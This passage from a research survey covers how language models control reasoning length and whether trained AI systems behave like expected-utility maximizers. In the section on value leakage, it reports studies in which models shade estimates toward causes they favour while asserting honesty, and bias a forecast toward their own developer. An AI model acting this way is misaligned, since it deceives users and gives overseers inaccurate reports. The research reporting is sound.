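The reward also makes the model fill the requested length when a shorter solution would do. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version that treats the requested length as an upper limit and earns more for a correct answer the further it stays below that limit. This version matched a model trained with the same 4,000-token context but no length instructions, and often needed half as many tokens as the first version. The user still chooses the limit, but within it the model uses fewer tokens on easier problems.

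If the penalty for length is too strong, training can make answers too short. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs to solve the problem. With a high penalty, even a correct long answer receives almost no reward, so training does little to reinforce it.

### Effort settings and routers

Developers now train length control into the models they sell. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three reasoning modes, each trained with its own length penalty and its own limit on text length. A later model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has a numerical effort scale instead, which customers can set to 50 (low), 75 (high) or 100 (max). Training covered only a few points on the scale, but the model produces intermediate lengths at values between them. On reasoning and software tests, accuracy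 rose steadily with effort, with the largest gains in the lower half of the range.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar scheme with a hard limit. The effort setting determines the budget for each attempt. An attempt that uses up its budget ends and gets no reward for correctness, and among equally correct solutions, shorter ones get more reward. The model therefore trains under what Russell and Subramanian called a fixed deadline, combined with a fixed time cost.

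Other companies offer similar controls. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that summarizes their documentation, lists an effort setting from none to max for OpenAI's reasoning models, one from low to max for Anthropic's Claude, and a thinking level for Google's Gemini. It also reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 lifted its average over eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% but used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

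A thinking budget differs from an effort setting in that it only caps how long a model can reason, so it has little effect when the model rarely reaches the cap. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 with limits of 32,000 and 4,000 thinking tokens per request. The model used a median of 420 tokens per turn under the high limit and 387 under the low one.

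A router makes the choice before any reasoning starts. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on how complex the request is and which tools it needs. In the example of the two questions, such a system has to judge which question is harder from the wording alone, without the evidence from the first 4,000 tokens.

Training a single model to choose its own mode has a further difficulty, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) calls routing collapse. The model chooses with a single token. If one mode earns slightly more reward at first, the model picks it more often, training reinforces that choice, and the model soon stops trying the other modes. It then cannot learn which questions the other modes would have been better for.

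Whether higher effort is worth the extra computation depends on the questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared low and high effort in GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, on 160 problems. Overall accuracy was 82.5% at low effort and 86.3% at high effort. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of the problems that people found hardest, but did not improve significantly on the easiest third.

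*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on one test rose from 65.0% to 96.3% with the first increase in effort, then was 97.3% and 95.3% at two higher levels. The final drop is well within the margin of error, so the last two increases seem not to have improved the score.

### Deadlines

Averages can also mislead when there is a deadline. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) simulated an automated laboratory in which a model decides whether to accept or reject a sample, and the system rejects the sample if the answer comes too late. They could calculate the best decision exactly, so they could measure how much each answer was worth.

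Without a deadline, thinking helped Claude Haiku 5.5 a great deal. In a version of the task that also let the model request more work on the sample, thinking reduced the average loss relative to the best decision from 0.268 to 0.057. Much of the improvement came from noticing that no time was left for further work. Barazandeh and colleagues detected no further improvement at medium or high effort, but high effort raised the cost per decision by about a third.

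With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the thinking answers that arrived on time were worth about 0.05 more than rejecting the sample, while the late ones would have been worth about 0.25 more. Answers with over 400 thinking tokens would have been worth 0.53 more, but none arrived in time. The model thought longest about the cases where its answer mattered most, so the deadline removed those answers. A designer who multiplied the share of answers on time by the average value of all thinking answers would have expected about twice the actual benefit of thinking.

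This complicates using performance profiles. If a model chooses how long to think, its slow answers are to different problems than its fast ones, so the designer has to record each answer's value together with its arrival time. Barazandeh and colleagues did not detect the same effect in Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already made good decisions in its fast mode.

### Overthinking

Researchers call it overthinking when a model reasons for longer than its answer requires. *ThinkBrake* (2025) measured this by stopping a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after every sentence of its reasoning and asking for an answer. Stopping at the best point for each problem, chosen in hindsight, improved its mathematics results by 8% and saved 54% of the thinking tokens.

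These figures overstate what any real stopping rule could achieve, because someone who knows the right answer chose the stopping points. Suppose a model switches between two answers and is right half the time wherever it is stopped. If its answers at ten stopping points are independent, at least one will be right in about 999 cases out of 1,000, but no rule the model could follow would be right more than half the time. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) likewise treats such hindsight results as reference points, not as policies a model could run.

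Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to show this. In the simplest, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange alongside irrelevant probability puzzles. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, improved on the code version with a larger reasoning budget.

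In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Adding a few examples of real students and their grades to the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. In one test, they asked the model to use a larger or smaller reasoning budget. In the other, they let it answer each question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. One of the most striking declines, DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% on the fruit question with five distractions, appeared only in the second test. This doesn't show that length caused the errors, because a confused model may write more. Claude Opus 4's decline on the same question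 appeared in both tests, so it is better evidence that longer reasoning did harm.

Gema and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests. Their experiments show that harmful overthinking occurs in models from 2025, but not that it is common. The results still contradict the doubling schedule's assumption that longer runs never give worse answers.

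*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compares reasoning models with people on the same problems. Both tend to take longer over problems that people find hard. On a set of visual puzzles, however, people's successful attempts at a given puzzle lasted longer than their failed ones, which suggests that some people gave up early. The models' failed attempts at a given puzzle were longer than their successful ones.

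This looks like a poor stopping rule, since the models kept computing when there was apparently little left to gain. The data can't prove that, because each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models. Even an optimal policy sometimes computes for a long time and gains little, as in the example from Hay and colleagues.

### Whether models weigh the value of further thought

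Most of these methods use the value of computation only during training, if at all. RaM's reward depends on the correct answer, which the model doesn't have when working on a new question. After training, the model has only a tendency to stop at certain points. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) makes a related criticism of RaM, that it optimizes the reasoning a model can already do without adding a component to monitor it.

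This need not be a defect by the standards of the 1990s. Hansen and Zilberstein's table of stopping decisions is also fixed in advance, but it gives different decisions for different states. A fair test of a trained model is whether it changes how long it reasons when the difficulty of the problem, the price of computation or the stakes change. Models do respond to difficulty, though imperfectly, and an effort setting lets them respond to price. The evidence that they respond to stakes is much weaker.

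*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. Each model saw all the problems and their point values, and had one token budget for the whole exam. It could work in any order, skip problems and return to them later. Dividing the budget is close to the problem that Conitzer and Sandholm proved hard, but a model could do reasonably well by starting with the questions that offer the most points per token.

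The models mostly worked through the problems in order and used fewer tokens on the later ones. The number of points a problem was worth had almost no effect on how many tokens the models used on it, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.11. In exams with 20 problems, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the problems. In one set of ten-problem exams, the seven models used about a third of their tokens on problems they had failed to solve even when given each one alone with a large token budget.

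The models' choice of problems matched the best choice, measured by points per token, no more often than chance would. Two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower when the hardest problems came first and were worth the fewest points than when the same problems came in the opposite order. On the 20-problem exams, giving each problem an equal share of the budget would have raised the score by 5 points on average.

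When the models were told to plan their budget, the smaller ones worked on 54% of the problems, up from 40%, but the points still had little influence. Fan and colleagues did not test the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may do better. Training a model mainly on single problems also does little to teach it how to share a budget.

Training on such exams seems to help. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) first taught models to predict how much reasoning a problem would need and whether it was worth attempting, then rewarded them for their total score under a strict limit. Mathematics scores rose by up to 417% over the best comparison method for the same model, though a gain that large means the comparison method scored very low. Fan and colleagues point out that these models still take the problems in a fixed order.

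Some systems do estimate the value of further thought while the model is running. *Re-FORC* (2025) predicts how much reward more thinking tokens would bring, and uses the prediction to continue, stop or switch to another model. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) trains a controller that reads the model's internal values at intervals during the reasoning. If stopping at a given point yields the answer y (1 if correct, 0 if not) at a total cost of C tokens, its utility is:

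u = y − λC

Here λ is the penalty per token. The controller first learns to predict the outcomes without using λ, and a separate stopping rule then learns when to stop for a given λ. If λ changes, only the stopping rule has to change. This is very close to Zilberstein's monitor, but the controller predicts from the state of the current run rather than from the average quality of earlier runs.

A reasoning model may already contain the information needed to stop thinking at the right time. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, conclude that it does, but that the usual way of sampling its text hides this. *Settle* (2026) trains the model to act on such information without a separate controller. It finds the point in finished chains of reasoning after which the short answer no longer changes, and trains the model to stop there.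 At run time the model only predicts the next token, so it again follows a policy fixed by training. A stable answer can also be wrong, and more thought might still have changed it.

All of these controllers mainly decide how long to reason. Russell and Wefald also wanted a program to choose which computation to run next, which a reasoning model does only through the text it writes. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gives a model a separate component that decides which piece of work to do next and how to use earlier results. In tests of three leading models on four benchmarks, this component did better than direct control in every matched comparison at the main budgets. It also used more of the budget, so some of its advantage may come from doing more computation rather than choosing it better.

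## Whether trained AI systems behave like expected-utility maximizers

The claim that a trained AI system approximates an expected-utility maximizer can mean that it gets close to the highest possible score on some task. It can also mean that the system has its own utility function and keeps pursuing it in situations its training never covered.

A robot trained to fetch coffee can score well without pursuing the goal its designer intended. Suppose the kitchen was at the east end of the corridor throughout training, and the robot now succeeds 99% of the time. Its program may drive east and pick up whatever is on the counter, or it may search the building for coffee, and either program would get the same score. If the kitchen moves to the west end, the robot that drives east will come back with nothing, while the one that searches will still bring coffee. The program could also look for red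 cups, because all the coffee in training came in them. That robot would still pursue a goal after the kitchen moved, but it would be looking for red cups rather than the coffee its designer wanted.

Calling a system a utility maximizer is uninformative unless the utility function predicts its behaviour. Any behaviour maximizes the function that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. Researchers therefore fit a utility function to some of a system's choices and check whether it predicts the rest.

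### From high scores to goals

People who expect advanced AI to behave like an expected-utility maximizer often start from its performance and reason as follows:

1. Training finds a program that scores close to the best its machine can achieve.
2. Such a program does not follow a plan when a plainly better one is available.
3. If an agent never does that, some utility function describes its choices.
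4. The agent will pursue the same utility function in new situations.

Training resembles the search for a bounded-optimal program. A neural network's architecture fixes its size and how much it computes per step. Each setting of its parameters is a different program, and training searches for a setting with a high average score on a set of problems.

But training changes the parameters a little at a time, in whichever direction raises the score. Suppose a rule of thumb scores 0.70, a planning program scores 0.90, and every partly built planner scores 0.60 because it interferes with the rule. A search that moves in small steps and accepts only improvements will keep the rule. Networks with billions of parameters may offer ways around such obstacles, and networks trained to play chess and Sokoban did learn to look ahead. But there is no general proof that training finds the best program a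 large network can run.

The training score is also a proxy. Designers want true and useful answers, but language models are scored on predicting the next word, pleasing human raters or passing automatic tests. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's systematic error into the average gap between its behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. A better search can close only the first gap.

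Even the best program may, like the agent that always took the left-hand item, contain no utility function. And a utility function that describes a system's past choices may not predict its new ones. The coffee robot's behavior in training is consistent with a preference for coffee, for red cups or for the east end of the corridor, and more training in the same building would not reveal which.

### Omohundro's argument

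The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argues that capable systems will become more rational on their own. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) claims that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that follows from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Omohundro (2008) adds that goal-seeking systems will have drives to model and improve their own operation, and then to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions.

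Limited resources are central to the argument in Omohundro's *rational agents have universal drives* (2013). A system does best when an extra hour of computing would be worth the same in each of its tasks, as in Zilberstein's division of time among components. The paper applies this principle to computation, storage and even the effort spent on proving theorems, and it treats any irrationality as an opportunity for self-improvement.

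The argument that AI systems will become expected-utility maximizers is most convincing for a system that already has stable goals and can examine and rewrite its own program. Such a system is in the same position as the designer in bounded optimality, and the best program it can write for a limited machine need not choose consistently, because removing an irrationality takes memory and time that may be more useful elsewhere. For a language model in training, the training procedure does the rewriting, and it responds only to flaws that lower the training score.

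### Coherence theorems

A related argument does not depend on self-improvement. It relies on supposed coherence theorems, which would show that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy if its choices fit no utility function. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another that it prefers. According to the argument, advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies, so they will behave as expected-utility maximizers.

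Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists. For instance, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not show that an agent who violates one of its four axioms will do badly by its own preferences.

Money-pump arguments are meant to fill that gap. They work against an agent with circular preferences that trades whenever it prefers the item on offer, but they are weaker against an agent that has no preference between some options. Suppose an agent prefers a new car to the same car with a scratch, but has no preference between a boat and either car. It might swap the new car for the boat and then the boat for the scratched car, and end up worse off. It can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an item it has already given up, so after swapping the new car for the boat, it would refuse the scratched car.

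No utility function describes this agent's preferences. It would have to give the boat the same utility as each of the cars, and so give the two cars the same utility, but the agent prefers the car without the scratch. The agent's preferences violate completeness, yet it still avoids the dominated outcome. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up post, states the general claim more precisely and proves it false.

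Some readers objected to the original post's title because the classical theorems exist and do concern a kind of coherence, though this is partly a dispute about the word "coherence". A more substantial reply is that agents with incomplete preferences may be hard to distinguish in practice from agents with complete ones. Once the agent has given up the new car, it acts as if it preferred the boat to the scratched car, so the longer it trades, the more its choices look like those of an agent with complete preferences. Thornley's point still blocks step 3 of the argument from performance, since good performance alone doesn't require a utility function.

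### More computing power

Under bounded optimality, once a machine can run a program that always takes the best action in time, its best program scores as high as a perfectly rational agent. This resembles the convergence that Horvitz wanted from flexible algorithms.

Bounded optimality concerns the best program a machine can run, but training may find a worse one, even when a larger network gives it more programs to search. The pressure to improve also weakens as the score approaches its maximum. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a flaw appears in one training problem out of a million, correcting it raises the average by at most a millionth. Training may never correct the flaw, although it could be serious if that kind of problem became common later.

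A program could also get the highest possible score on its training problems by storing the right responses. More computing power therefore makes expected-utility maximization possible in more environments, but experiments are needed to show whether trained systems come closer to it.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

In the best-known of these experiments, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) tested 18 open and 5 proprietary language models, from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each model to choose between pairs of these, usually repeating each prompt ten times and showing the options in both orders.

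They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the average is 1 for x and 0 for the other option, and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices it was not fitted to, the better a single utility function describes the model.

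The fit improved steadily with model size. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if choices were made by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, at the average utility of its prizes.

These results come from forced choices between two options. The team also asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases. That share also rose with scale, but the utility function still did not predict many of the choices.

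More capable models did not move closer to the textbook ideal in every respect. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money after n months is proportional to 1/(1 + kn), and more capable models fitted this curve better. With k = 0.2, an agent prefers $1,000 now to $1,300 in three months, because $1,300 / 1.6 is only about $813. It also prefers $1,300 in 15 months to $1,000 in 12, because $1,300 / 4 is $325 and $1,000 / 3.4 is about $294. If it applies the same curve a year later, it will change its mind and take the $1,000. The experiment tested only present choices, so it does not show whether models reverse their plans this way.

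### Choices with consequences

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models perform the tasks they chose, because a model loses nothing by stating a preference about world events. The researchers tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as putting words in alphabetical order or inventing metaphors. In the other experiments, it chose which of two questions to answer or which of two professional tasks to begin.

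More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, which supports the trend Mazeika and colleagues reported. The gap between the most and least popular types of question was usually large enough to predict the choice between them 97% of the time.

The models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models. They also strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. Wang and colleagues doubt that training objectives explain many of these preferences, since training often rewards models for doing tedious work. If they are right, models are becoming more coherent in pursuing goals other than the score that training maximized. But the rewards used to train many of these models are not public, so an unknown part of the training may have produced the preferences.

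### What happens when the question changes

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this finding depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries, using two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that offered it.

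Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, so the two studies measure slightly different things. A ranking under forced choice is also more than noise. If an indifferent model always picked option A, as GPT-4o tended to do when it had no clear preference, averaging over both orders would produce a tie. But no single utility function yields both a ranking of countries and a consistent answer of "No preference". At least one of the two formats must measure something other than a utility function, perhaps a trained habit of giving the impartial answer when it is available.

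Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings barely changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, altered the punctuation, relabelled the options or placed the questions among pages of software code. They report these checks only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

Khan and colleagues gave 180 opinion-survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between the answers of people in different countries. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

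### One ranking or several

A utility function can predict most of a model's choices and still miss a pattern in the rest. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such patterns in seven open-weight models. Each model compared every pair of 50 items in four areas: people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, jokes, isotope half-lives and US city populations.

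Chawla and colleagues used a stricter test than counting cycles. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Any model with a single ranking meets this condition if the random noise in its judgements is the same for every item. All seven models violated it by more than would be expected from chance, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

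The noise may differ from item to item, though. The formula Mazeika and colleagues used gives each outcome its own variance, and a single ranking can then violate the 70% condition. But a single ranking still cannot produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, in which each choice is the more frequent of the two.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches among several internally consistent rankings. A model that uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. They estimated the effective number of rankings behind each model's choices. This number is 2 for a model that uses two rankings equally often, and about 1.4 if it uses one of them 90% of the time.

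| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |

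The asterisks mark estimates for which the fitting procedure worked poorly. The number of rankings varies too much between models and subjects to give a general figure. Several models' answers also required more than one ranking for city populations, where there is a correct order, so some of the inconsistency may come from patchy knowledge instead of competing values. All seven models are fairly small, so the results do not contradict the finding that coherence rises with capability.

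In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' judgments are consistent about the size of preferences as well as their order. Six language models read a description of a user and estimated the most that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In other questions, they estimated how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another. For example, a user who would pay up to $400 for one flight and $300 for another should be indifferent between them when the first costs $100 more.

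The answers to the two kinds of question still disagreed after averaging over repeated calls, and no single set of dollar values reproduced them. The models were judging on behalf of someone else, so the answers don't reveal the models' own preferences. But the disagreement is a reason for caution about extracting a utility function from a model's answers and letting a program act on it.

### From preferences to behaviour

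A system that pursues a utility function should work harder when more utility is at stake. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utility functions, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. One version of the prompt promised that, if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high. The other version promised an outcome it had ranked low. Three language models judged which text was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised. The main comparison used 8,400 pairs of prompts, and others changed different parts of the prompt.

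| Prompt | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better when asked to, but promising them an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference. They may not have believed in the sponsor, although their work did get worse when the promised outcome was harmful. The promised outcomes were also mostly similar good deeds, such as saving the lives of people from one country or another, so a model might rank them consistently and still care about them almost equally.

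Other evidence suggests that models' values do affect their behavior. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet and promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one example, an estimate of at most 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate step by step to 36 million, while repeatedly asserting in its reasoning that it was being honest.

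In a more realistic test, a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned possibly investing in a company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was its developer, Anthropic, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its developer, Google.

In the giraffe task, a model could bring about the better outcome by changing a number, while in the writing competition it had to produce better work. That might explain the different results, but an expected-utility maximizer would do both. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues did find that models put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. They describe many of the biases as small and do not claim that models pursue these values in other contexts. In several tests, they also inferred the values from the behaviour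 they wanted to explain. The evidence so far supports preferences that influence some decisions, but not a utility function that governs behaviour in general.

### Random and systematic errors

A capable system that pursued the wrong goal would keep failing in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues tested whether models fail this way by giving a model the same question at least 30 times and splitting its average error into two parts:

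error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100 and an error-incoherence of 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but its error-incoherence is 1. For multiple-choice questions, the team used a similar formula for probabilities.

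They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, longer attempts were much less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

Longer reasoning may result from incoherence rather than cause it. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

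Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the trend for hard questions was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned where the target was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

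Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also argue that systems that act as optimizers of a fixed objective are a tiny fraction of all possible systems, so one is unlikely to appear without considerable effort. This rarity proves little by itself, because networks that translate French well are also a tiny fraction of all possible networks, and training finds them by selecting for translation. Whether training also selects for optimization depends on the tasks.

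Error-incoherence is also a ratio, so it can rise while a model gets better at reaching its target. For example, if bias² falls from 60 to 5 and variance falls from 40 to 15, total error falls from 100 to 20, but error-incoherence rises from 0.40 to 0.75. Most of the tasks also had a clear right answer, which left little opportunity to observe whether the models had goals of their own.

Random errors are easier to remove than systematic ones. When the team averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. If bias² is 20 and variance is 80, averaging 16 answers reduces the variance to 5, and error-incoherence falls from 0.80 to 0.20. An agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again. Where developers can correct random errors, most of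 the remaining error will be systematic. Hägele and colleagues worry that if the training objective is badly specified, the gap between that objective and the designers' intentions will become the main source of error as models become more capable.
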